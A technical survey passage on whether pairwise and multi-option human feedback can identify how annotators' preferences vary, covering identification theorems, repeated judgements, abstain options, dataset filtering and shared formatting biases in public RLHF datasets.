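
*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives an example in which one comparison per person can't identify f. Half the annotators hold b and half hold −b. Their probabilities of choosing A, σ(b·d) and 1 − σ(b·d), average to ½ for every b, including b = 0, so a sharply divided population produces the same data as an indifferent one.

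Some cancellation occurs in most populations. Let f(b) be the share of annotators with weights b and f(−b) the share with exactly opposite weights. The pooled probability of choosing A is then

½ + the sum of [f(b) − f(−b)] × (σ(b·d) − ½),

with one term for each pair of opposite tastes. (If f is continuous, the sum becomes an integral.) The choices therefore depend on f only through the gaps f(b) − f(−b). In the earlier example with 60% of annotators on one side and 40% on the other, the gap is 20 percentage points. It is also 20 points if 20% prefer A and everyone else clicks at random, which is why the two populations look the same.

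When there are only two types of annotator, their tastes cancel only if they are exactly opposite, but with a continuous distribution some cancellation is hard to avoid. Suppose weights on formality are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of annotators have a negative weight, and they cancel against another 16% with the opposite positive weights. The comparisons can reveal the tastes of the remaining 68%, but they can't be used to tell whether the other 32% are all clicking at random or half of them love formality and half hate it. A designer who assumes the distribution is normal can still estimate its standard deviation, but only because that assumption rules out these alternatives.

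In this model, pairwise comparisons reveal the average taste if the designer can compare responses that barely differ. Near zero, σ is almost linear with slope ¼, so the share choosing A is about ½ plus a quarter of the average of b·d. In the college example, 80% of users lost 1 from the grant information and 20% gained 10. Together they chose it 41.5% of the time, the same rate as a population in which everyone lost 0.34. If a tenth of the information had a tenth of the effect on everyone, the divided population would choose it 52.6% of the time and the uniform one 49.1%. This doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues' proof that pooled comparisons don't identify average utility, because the proof lets each person's utilities take any values and doesn't assume they are a weighted sum of features.

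### A feature that everyone values

The ambiguity disappears if everyone values some feature in the same direction. Suppose every annotator gives accuracy a positive weight. Then no two annotators can have exactly opposite tastes, because one of them would have to give accuracy a negative weight. So whenever f(b) is positive, f(−b) is zero, and the gap between them is f(b).

Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, prove this for a related model that doesn't fix the shape of the noise. They credit the assumption to Ichimura and Thompson (1998) and give price as an example, since people generally prefer to pay less. They also require features to vary over their whole possible range. Even then, small errors in the choice probabilities can produce large errors in f, so their estimator has to smooth the data.

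They point out that the data can contradict the assumption. If everyone values accuracy, the positive gaps must add up to 100%. If 5% of annotators click at random, the gaps add up to 95%, and the comparisons don't show whether the remaining 5% are indifferent or divided. The feature everyone values doesn't have to be one the designer wants to reward. If every annotator liked longer answers, that bias would identify f just as well.

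### Choosing among three

Designers can avoid this assumption by asking each annotator to choose the best of three responses. Suppose one answer opens with a joke and the other two are plain and otherwise equal. An annotator who gives the joke a weight of b chooses it with probability

exp(b) / (exp(b) + 2).

| Weight on the joke | Joke chosen over one plain answer | Joke chosen over two plain answers |
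| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33% |
| 1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 37% |
| 2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 43% |

With two options, an indifferent annotator chooses the joke half the time, and liking it raises that chance by as much as an equal dislike lowers it. With three options, the indifferent annotator chooses the joke a third of the time. Liking it can raise that by up to two thirds, but disliking it can lower it by at most one third, so opposite tastes no longer cancel. For small weights, the joke's share is approximately

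1/3 + 2/9 × (average of b) + 1/27 × (average of b²).

The last term measures how strongly people feel in either direction. For pairs, that term is zero.

A third option also helps distinguish between two explanations of the earlier example, in which a joke beat any other answer 60% of the time. Half of annotators could have chosen the joke 90% of the time and half 30%, or the figures could have been 80% and 40%. If annotators chose among the joke and two other answers at once, the joke would win 49.7% of the time under the first explanation and 45.8% under the second.

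Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) prove the general theorem in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to human feedback. If each person chooses once from at least three options, the choices of infinitely many people determine f completely, whatever its shape, under three conditions.

- **Moments.** Let mₖ be the average of the k-th power of the length of b. These averages must be finite, and the sum of 1/mₖ^(1/k) over all k must be infinite.
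- **Features.** The features of every option must vary in all directions around zero.
- **Independence.** People's tastes must be unrelated to the features of the options they see.

The first is known as Carleman's condition. Choices near the point where all the options are alike reveal the averages of b, b² and higher powers, and the condition ensures that only one distribution has those averages. If nobody's b is longer than 10, each term of the sum is at least 1/10, so the sum is infinite. The normal and exponential distributions also satisfy the condition, but the lognormal distribution, which economists sometimes use for weights that can't be negative, does not.

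The second condition can hold even if features vary only within a narrow range, whereas Gautier and Kitamura need them to vary without limit. But the features must vary separately. If accuracy and clarity always rose and fell together, only the sum of their weights would affect choices. Strictly, the condition also excludes features that are either present or absent, such as a joke. The designer can include a joke in one or two of the three answers, which gives only two probabilities, far too few to determine a continuous distribution.

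The third condition is a version of unconfoundedness, so it would fail for Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical experts, who see more jargon than other people and may also like it more. Assigning responses at random would satisfy the condition.

The theorem also relies on the logit's assumption that the noise in each option is independent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recall Gérard Debreu's 1960 objection that this assumption treats near-duplicates as separate options. Suppose the two plain answers are almost identical and annotators don't care about jokes. They might first decide at random between joking and plain, and so choose the joke half the time, whereas the logit predicts a third. The logit can fit a 50% share against both one and two plain answers only if half of annotators always choose the joke and half never do. A designer who used near-duplicates could therefore mistake complete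 indifference for extreme disagreement.

### Many comparisons from one person

A third option is unnecessary if each person makes enough different comparisons. Suppose an annotator chooses the more accurate response 88% of the time when it is one unit more accurate, and the clearer response 73% of the time when it is one unit clearer. The log-odds of these choices are 2 and 1, which are the annotator's weights on accuracy and clarity. In general, Chidambaram and colleagues show that the weights are uniquely determined if the compared pairs differ in as many independent directions as there are features. Repeating this for many people would give f.

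They note that realistic reward models may use very many features, so each person would have to judge very many pairs. Their result also assumes that each person's choice probabilities are known, although a single judgement gives only a yes or a no. A designer with 1,000 features would therefore need far more than 1,000 judgements from each annotator to estimate the weights precisely.

### An experiment with opposed personalities

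Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option with simulated people who chose the phrase that best matched their personality. The phrases came from a dataset of 990, each with a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. The simulated population had three types of people. The first two types, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite weights on the traits, and the third had different weights. Each person made one choice, from either two or three phrases.

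The method estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, uses these estimates to train a separate language model for each type, and repeats both steps. For each type, the table gives the accuracy of the trained model that suits it best.

| Training | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |
| Types inferred, three options | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
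| Types inferred, two options | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| One model for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |

The third option improved accuracy on the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what the researchers achieved when they knew the types. On the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three options than with two, and the single model did better than both. Three options gave better results for all three types when the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred phrase.

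Some of the improvement may come from having more information per choice rather than from identification, since someone who picks one phrase out of three reveals that it beats two others instead of one. The experiment used three discrete types and traits with only three possible scores, so it doesn't test whether the method could recover a continuous distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum and that their fitting method is sensitive to its starting point.

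### Utilities that rise and fall together

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues model variation in tastes without assuming known features or independent noise. They give each response a normally distributed utility and allow these utilities to be correlated. They prove that choices among three responses can identify the correlations, apart from the usual changes of scale and level. Pairwise comparisons can't identify them, as the discussion of pooled comparisons explained.

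Suppose A, B and C have the same average utility, so every pair splits evenly. A wins a three-way choice if it beats both of the others, which happens with probability

¼ + arcsin(ρ) / 2π,

where ρ is the correlation between A's lead over B and its lead over C. If the three utilities are independent and equally spread out, ρ is 0.5 and A wins a third of the time. If the utilities of B and C have a correlation of 0.8, ρ rises to 0.9 and A wins 43% of the time, because people who dislike B tend to dislike C too. The designer can therefore calculate ρ from A's share.

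When the averages differ, the pairwise choices determine each average gap relative to its spread, and the three-way choices then determine the correlations. The choices within a set of three responses don't fix that set's scale. But when two sets share a pair, the spread of that pair's gap must be the same in both, which puts all the sets on one scale.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also bound the number of choices needed. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and they prove that no method can do much better. However, the bound also contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Three responses have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound therefore shows how the requirement grows, but it is too large to help decide how many annotators to hire.

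In the simulations, each model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted that person's choice between two others. When all the items had the same average utility and strong correlations, the model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time and the one trained on pairs 50%. When the averages also differed, both were right 95% of the time, so the correlations that can't be identified from pairs don't always matter for prediction.

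They ran the same test on people's preferences for sushi, jokes and films, using 16 combinations of data and item features. The correlated model was more accurate with three-way choices than with pairs in all 16, by one to five percentage points. But an ordinary logit, which ignores correlations, matched that three-way accuracy to the nearest point in 14 of them when trained on pairs. Of the other two, it was one point better in one and two points worse in the other. Some items in these datasets are much more popular than others, and a model gets most of its accuracy from learning which ones.

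Correlations matter more when someone has to choose several items. All the models selected fatty tuna as the best single sushi. For a menu of two, the ordinary logit added another kind of tuna, which appealed to many of the same people. The model trained on three-way choices selected tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion and tends to appeal to people who like tuna less. More people in the test data found their favourite on the menu with sea urchin. Choosing two drafts for a chatbot to offer is a similar problem.

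### Bounds from pairs

A designer who has only pairwise comparisons can still narrow down the distribution of preferences. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) assume each person has a fixed ranking of the options, but make no assumptions about features or noise. The unknowns are the shares of people with each possible ranking. Every observed choice probability is a sum of some of these shares, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest values of any share that fit the data.

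Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. The share of people who rank A first must then be between 40% and 70%. At one extreme, 70% of people rank them A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A. At the other, 40% rank them A, B, C, 30% rank them B, A, C and 30% rank them C, A, B. More comparisons of the same pairs wouldn't narrow the range, but asking people to choose their favorite of all three would reveal the exact share.

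If the designer observes choices from all three responses as well as from each pair, they can identify the share of people who hold each ranking. For example, the people who rank the responses A, B, C are those who choose B over C but switch to A when it is added. Their share is the percentage who choose B from B and C minus the percentage who choose B from all three. Sher and colleagues prove that this doesn't work for four or more responses, even if the designer observes choices from every subset. Seven responses have 5,040 rankings, but choices from all their subsets give only 441 probabilities.

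Assuming that everyone prefers more of each good feature doesn't solve the problem if there are at least four responses such that, in any pair of them, each is better than the other on some feature. The similar assumption in Gautier and Kitamura's theorem is enough only because their model also makes utility a weighted sum of features. Sher and colleagues find that choices from all subsets do identify some useful quantities, including the share of people who would rank a response third and the share who would prefer one menu to another.

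Comparisons also give bounds when each person has an ideal response and prefers whichever option is closer to it. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, by Tatli, Chen and Korlakai Vinayak, studies this model with one noiseless comparison per person. If responses differ in a single feature, the comparisons identify the share of people whose ideal lies in each interval between the midpoints of the compared pairs. Suppose answers are 100, 200 and 400 words long. If 20% of people prefer 100 words to 200, then 20% have an ideal length below 150. If 35% prefer 100 words to 400, then 35% have an ideal below 250, so 15% have one between 150 and 250.

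With two features, each pair divides the plane along a line, and the lines cross to form regions. Ten lines can create up to 56 regions, but the choices give only 11 independent equations for the share of people in each region. If 60% of people are on one side of the first line and 70% are on one side of the second, between 30% and 60% are on both of those sides. To get a single estimate, Tatli and colleagues assume that neighbouring regions contain similar numbers of people relative to their size. This is plausible for many tastes, but the comparisons can't confirm it.

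This ambiguity comes from the limited number of pairs. No two people in the model disagree about every possible pair, so opposite tastes can't cancel as they do in the random coefficients logit. If the designer could ask about lines in every direction and position, the answers would determine the whole distribution, by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold's 1936 theorem.

### What the distribution leaves undecided

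Even a designer who knew f exactly would have to decide how to combine people's tastes. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward learned from human feedback as dependent on aggregation. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 from a formal tone and 20% lose 3. The average gain is 0.2, so a designer who maximises average utility would choose the formal tone. Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimising the largest *regret*, which is how much worse off a group is than under the model that suits it best. A formal tone gives the minority a regret of 3, while an informal one gives the majority a regret of only 1, so a designer following their rule would choose the informal tone. In a simulation based on opinion surveys from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 under an approximate version of the rule and 3.18 under a single model trained on everyone.

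We also can't tell from f which weights are biases. And omitted-variable bias can distort the weights, for instance if accurate answers tend to sound confident and the list of features leaves out tone.

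## Telling stable disagreement from noise and forced choices

An annotator who finds two responses equally good still has to pick one if the interface offers no other option. The models so far treat every choice, including this one, as a possibly noisy expression of taste. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies how to separate lasting disagreement from passing whims and from choices made without any preference. It doesn't assume Bradley–Terry scores or a small number of annotator types.

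### Three quantities for each comparison

At any moment, a person comparing responses A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference. Let m be a person's chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B. Someone who always prefers A has m = 1, and someone who always prefers B has m = −1. Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities for each comparison:

- **Average direction (μ).** This is the average of m over all annotators.
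- **Persistent disagreement (τ).** This is the variance of m between annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if half of them always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- **Undecided share (α).** This is the average chance of having no strict preference, whether because the responses seem equal or because the person can't compare them.

They assume that undecided people who have to choose toss a fair coin. Annotators then choose A with probability (1 + μ)/2, so if 70% choose A, μ is 0.4. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal nothing else. Every combination of τ and α fits the data equally well as long as

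α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

With 70% choosing A, the undecided share could be anything from 0 to 60%, and persistent disagreement anything from 0 to 0.84.

An even split is open to the most interpretations. The table shows three populations that would each produce an even split, and how each would respond to further questions.

| Population | μ | τ | α | Disagree with themselves when asked again | Would choose "no preference" |
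| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A designer might average out the noise in the wavering population, train separate models for the two camps, and ask the undecided people a better question. But the designer can't tell from the forced choices which of these to do. Each response also has the same Borda count in all three populations, so standard training would treat the populations alike.

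### Asking the same annotator twice

If 70% of annotators choose A, two different annotators disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If everyone simply had a 70% chance of choosing A, people would also disagree with themselves 42% of the time. Firm views make people more consistent with themselves than with one another, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates of disagreement is exactly τ/2. If annotators disagree with themselves only 20% of the time, then

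τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44.

Different populations can produce the same 70% for A and 20% self-disagreement. Half of annotators might always choose A, while 10% always choose B and 40% are undecided. Or nobody might be undecided, with about 76% of people choosing A 89% of the time and the other 24% choosing it 11% of the time. The repeated comparisons still lower the maximum possible undecided share from 60% to 40%.

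The discussion of annotator types described two populations that can't be distinguished by their pooled choices, but can be by repeating the same comparisons. People would disagree with themselves 39% of the time in the population split 60/40 between opposite preferences, and 48% of the time in the population where 80% click at random.

If 100 people answer the same question twice and 20 change their answer, the standard error on τ is about 0.08, even if the designer knows the 70% figure exactly. Few datasets have that many judgements of one pair. A designer with a few repeats on each of many pairs could still estimate the average τ but couldn't tell which pairs divide people.

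### Adding an abstain option

An abstain button reveals α directly. In the worked example, the population that is 40% undecided would answer A 50% of the time, B 10% and "no preference" 40%. The population with no undecided people would answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. Subtracting B's share from A's gives μ = 0.4 in both cases.

Asking each person once, even with the button, doesn't show whether disagreement is persistent. The 50/10/40 answers could come from people with fixed views, or from identical people who each give the three answers with those probabilities. Asking everyone twice, with the button available both times, identifies all three quantities and shows whether the same people are undecided each time. If 40% of people are always undecided, 40% will press the button twice, but if everyone is undecided 40% of the time, only 16% will.

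Saravanan and colleagues simulated a designer who had to choose between averaging out noise, personalising the model and asking for more information. With anonymous choices alone, the designer did little better than guessing. Repeats alone didn't show when to ask for more information, and abstentions alone didn't separate noise from lasting disagreement. With both repeats and abstentions, the designer reliably chose correctly. However, the simulated annotators satisfied every assumption of the theory, and real annotators may not.

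### When annotators remember their answers

The formula for τ requires a person's two answers to be independent, given that person's chances of each answer. Memory can break this assumption. Suppose everyone has the same 70% chance of choosing A, so that τ is 0, but people remember and repeat their earlier answer 52% of the time. Two independent answers would differ 42% of the time, but these people's answers differ in only 0.48 × 42% = 20% of cases. The designer then calculates a τ of 0.44, although there is no persistent disagreement.

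A mood that lasts through both judgements has the same effect. A real change of taste between the two judgements has the opposite effect, because it makes people less consistent with themselves.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting at least 20 other items between repeats and using separate sessions where possible. It estimates that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. A designer could also vary the delay. If people disagree with themselves much more after a week than after ten minutes, either they remembered their answers at ten minutes or their tastes changed during the week. The data can refute independence outright only if people disagree with themselves more than with others, because the formula then gives a negative variance, which is impossible.

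### When undecided annotators don't toss a coin

The assumption of a fair coin matters even more, because without it the designer can't be sure which response people prefer on average either. Undecided annotators might click whichever response is longer or looks more polished. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the designer doesn't know how undecided people choose, 70% for A is compatible with any μ from −0.3 to 0.7. At the lower end, 30% of people prefer B and nobody prefers A, but A still wins because the other 70% have no preference and all click it.

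Randomising the order solves part of this problem. If undecided people click whatever comes first, their clicks will split evenly between the two responses. The designer must randomise the order again for each repeat, or a habit of clicking on the left will look like a firm preference. Randomising doesn't help if undecided people click the longer response.

There is also reason to doubt that people who feel torn choose as if flipping a coin. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites growing evidence that they hesitate, act inconsistently and report low confidence when they have to choose.

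An abstain button removes the need to assume that annotators with no preference choose as if by coin flip, but it works only if people press it solely when they have no preference. Annotators with a slight preference might press it to save effort. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), which used a "no preference" option in listening tests, acknowledges that including the option goes against the international standard ISO 5495 and that researchers still debate its effects.

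### Why repeats miss a shared bias

Suppose everyone would choose A 30% of the time if length didn't matter, but A is longer and a shared liking for length raises this to 70%. Two answers then differ 42% of the time, whether they come from one annotator or two. The designer correctly concludes that τ is 0 and μ is 0.4, but learns nothing about the bias, which is part of μ because it pushes every answer toward A. An abstain button doesn't help either, because these annotators really do prefer the longer response.

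Both a bias that only some annotators have and a legitimate difference in values contribute to τ. In the worked example, the half of annotators who always choose A might be experts who have spotted an error in B, or they might always choose the longer response. Saravanan and colleagues describe τ as a statistical quantity that may reflect either value differences or a nuisance. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person could pass every consistency check while answering a different question from the one the designer asked.

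### How often people agree with themselves

There are few direct measurements of how consistently people judge AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called a response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. In some of the other 24 cases, they may have answered "about the same" rather than reversed their choice.

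No two participants in that study judged the same pair, so we can't calculate τ from it, but the 68% self-agreement rate suggests an upper limit on τ. Two annotators can't be expected to disagree more than half the time, so if people disagree with themselves 32% of the time on some pair, τ is at most 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36 for that pair.

People were steadier in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which presented the same moral scenarios repeatedly. In the larger of its two studies, most participants gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, though only 5 of 52 never changed an answer. On controversial scenarios, individual stability ranged from 50%, the level expected from random answers, to 100%. Stability was significantly higher on scenarios where nearly everyone agreed, so some of the apparent disagreement over values on controversial scenarios is probably noise.

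*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a different pattern for ratings of how similar two responses are. When raters saw a pair again in reverse order, their new rating was always within one point of their old one on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This looks like stable disagreement, although staying within one point is a lenient test and the raters were judging similarity, not stating preferences.

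Some researchers report the reliability of averages instead. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertisements in chatbot answers, split its judgements into random halves and found almost the same overall preferences in both, with a reliability of about 0.97. This is useful for ranking advertisements, but it can't show that individuals' preferences are stable. If a thousand people each chose A with a probability of 70%, independently every time, the two halves would also have nearly identical averages.

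Self-consistency is also an unreliable measure of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes tying annotators' pay to it, on the grounds that a fully committed annotator should be highly consistent over time. This scheme would pay someone in full for always clicking on the longer response, but an honest annotator with no preference would lose money if forced to choose, since tossing a coin produces 50% self-disagreement however carefully they read.

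### What a tie means

People often decline to choose when they can. In the final data of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants answered "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements (18%). Forcing them to choose in those cases would have created 148 preferences that they didn't report.

A tie doesn't always mean that the responses are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found, in three datasets of users comparing two language models, that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted ties better than the closeness of the models' ratings. Rating systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. Skipping that step improved predictions of later results by a relative 1% to 3%, even though those results still included ties.

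*CoArena* (2026), a site for comparing AI agents, lets judges say that both results are unacceptable. The site stores this answer separately because it is information about quality, but counts it as a tie in the ratings. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a single abstain button identifies only the total share of abstentions. To learn how many people find the responses equal and how many can't compare them, the designer needs a button for each.

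### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several judgements per pair. Leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

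| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. But the reward models they tested favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

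The 39% figure can't establish this conclusion by itself. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and if they all had identical tastes but each picked the worse response 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on about 40% of pairs. The evidence for differing tastes therefore rests on the researchers' reading of the examples. Their reading is plausible, since people may well differ over which answer they want when one has 356 words and the other 53. But the same person may also want the long answer one day and the short one the next. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation for this reason. Having the same annotators judge some MultiPref pairs again would show how much of the disagreement over length is lasting.

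### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts once, from 0 (harmless) to 100. The annotators did not compare pairs of responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues had no repeated ratings, so they measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculating how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's ratings.

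A high ratio can reflect careful judgement rather than inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at every level of harm, so a theme can contain both mild and serious requests. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 will have a high ratio, while someone who gives every privacy question 80 will have a low one. This may partly explain why people with below-median ratios gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

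To measure the effect on verdicts, they drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of low-ratio raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of high-ratio raters reversed it on 11. The 17 reversals are 11% of the 150 prompts, not 18.6%, though the two counts together come to 18.7%. Many of the prompts are also borderline, so a small change in the panel can reverse their verdicts. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects verdicts, but it doesn't show that the excluded raters lacked stable views.

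Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence of instability from PRISM, where some people happened to score an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to report, and that in 14 the person had made one up on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so we can't tell from them how common such instability is. Unstable scores also don't necessarily mean unstable choices, since someone whose scores drift by 30 points may still prefer the same response every time.

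## What real feedback data show about the assumptions

The theorems so far make assumptions about the data as well as the annotators. Some require a record of who made each choice, some require several people to judge the same pair, and some require annotators to compare more than two responses at a time. The table shows how four public datasets compare on these requirements.

The oldest of the four datasets is HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers produced it by chatting with a model and picking one of two replies at each turn. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models, often about values or controversial topics. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired specialists to judge general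 answers, answers about science and code, and answers in 13 languages. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the Community Alignment dataset in five countries.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | HelpSteer3-Preference | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 40,476 | 233,319 |
| Annotator identities | No | Yes, as codes | None in the published examples | Yes, as codes |
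| People judging each pair or set | 1 | 1 | 3 to 5, with 3 kept | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Judgements per person | About 1,470 (average) | 19 (median) | About 19 (average, after filtering) | 67 (median) |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | Up to 4, then 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ties | Removed | Possible, as equal scores | Not for individuals | No |
| Author of the prompts | The annotators | The annotators | Users of other chatbots | Both researchers and annotators |

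Methods that compare annotators can't use HH-RLHF because it lacks stable annotator identifiers. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena lacks stable user identifiers too. The example records in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* give each annotator's score and reasons but no identifier linking one person's judgements across pairs.

Community Alignment comes closest to meeting the theorems' requirements. It has annotator identities, shared prompts and four options per prompt, which is enough for Fox and colleagues' theorem, which requires at least three options. But there is little overlap in the prompts that annotators judged. If ten people judge each of the 2,582 shared prompts, each annotator judges about seven of them on average. With ten judgements per prompt, the estimated share preferring an option also has a standard error of 16 percentage points when people are evenly split between two options.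 Kruskal's theorem requires many people's joint answers to the same three questions, and few people will have answered the same three unless the researchers assigned prompts in blocks.

This may not matter much to a designer who is willing to assume that a few known features of a response explain people's choices, because a model built on that assumption can combine judgements of different prompts.

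### Disagreement removed before release

Two of the datasets omit some disagreement that a designer might want to study. Anthropic kept a comparison in HH-RLHF only if the crowdworker expressed a preference stronger than the weakest option. This removed near-ties, which help show how small a gap in quality is.

Wang and colleagues filter more heavily. Their annotators score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers keep only the three scores that agree most. They discard the pair if those scores differ by more than two points, or if any annotator said that neither response was valid.

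They report very high agreement, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and attribute it partly to the filtering. Filtering could produce high agreement even among people with no preferences. If five annotators tossed coins to choose between −2 and 2, at least three would land on the same score, so the three scores left after filtering would agree perfectly.

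The filter also exaggerates real preferences. If each of five annotators has a 60% chance of giving A the better score, and they all use the same two scores, A wins the filtered verdict 68% of the time. A designer who treated that verdict as one person's choice would infer a gap of 0.77 when the true gap is 0.41. Reliability models would go wrong too, because they assume that annotators err independently, while the filter keeps scores because they agree.

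In this example the filter doesn't change which response wins more often, so a designer who wants only the order loses little. A designer who wants to know how strong a preference is or whether a minority disagrees loses more. The unfiltered scores would be more useful for most of the methods in the earlier sections.

### Formatting and confidence

Several methods treat whatever annotators agree on as the intended preference, so it matters whether annotators also agree on things the designer doesn't want. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such preferences without listing candidates beforehand. They converted each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other for each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This kind of network describes each input with only a few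 of its learned features, in this case about four out of 32 for each pair.

A language model described each feature from example pairs. The researchers kept a description only if it also matched the feature on new pairs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results, including one from SHP, a set of Reddit comments.

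| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Chatbot Arena | +19 |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | HH-RLHF | +7 |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of an answer | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | SHP | +8 |
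| Definitive opinions rather than neutrality | PRISM | −8 |
| An optimistic answer that omits criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |

The change is the difference between a response's win rate when it has more of the feature and its win rate when the other response does. A change of 48 percentage points therefore means that bullet points beat paragraphs about 74% of the time, which is roughly the effect of a one-point gap in Bradley–Terry scores. Formatting is the clearest candidate for a shared bias, because people prefer structured answers in all the datasets that Movva and colleagues compared.

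These figures exclude the effect of length. When the researchers removed this control, features resembling length appeared among the preferences. Not everyone shares this preference, though. In *Diverging Preferences*, the amount of detail was the most common reason for disagreement about a pair.

The evidence on whether people prefer confident replies is mixed. HH-RLHF annotators penalised uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. But many of the uncertain replies also failed to answer the question, which is a good reason to reject them. PRISM participants, who often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, preferred neutral answers to definitive opinions, though they also disliked replies in which the model declined to give any view.

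Community Alignment has enough judgements per person to estimate how these preferences vary. The weight on prose instead of lists averages −0.37 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.42. From this, the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. Annotators are more divided on this feature than on any other. The weight on practical suggestions, for example, averages 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so under the same model only about 4% of annotators dislike them.

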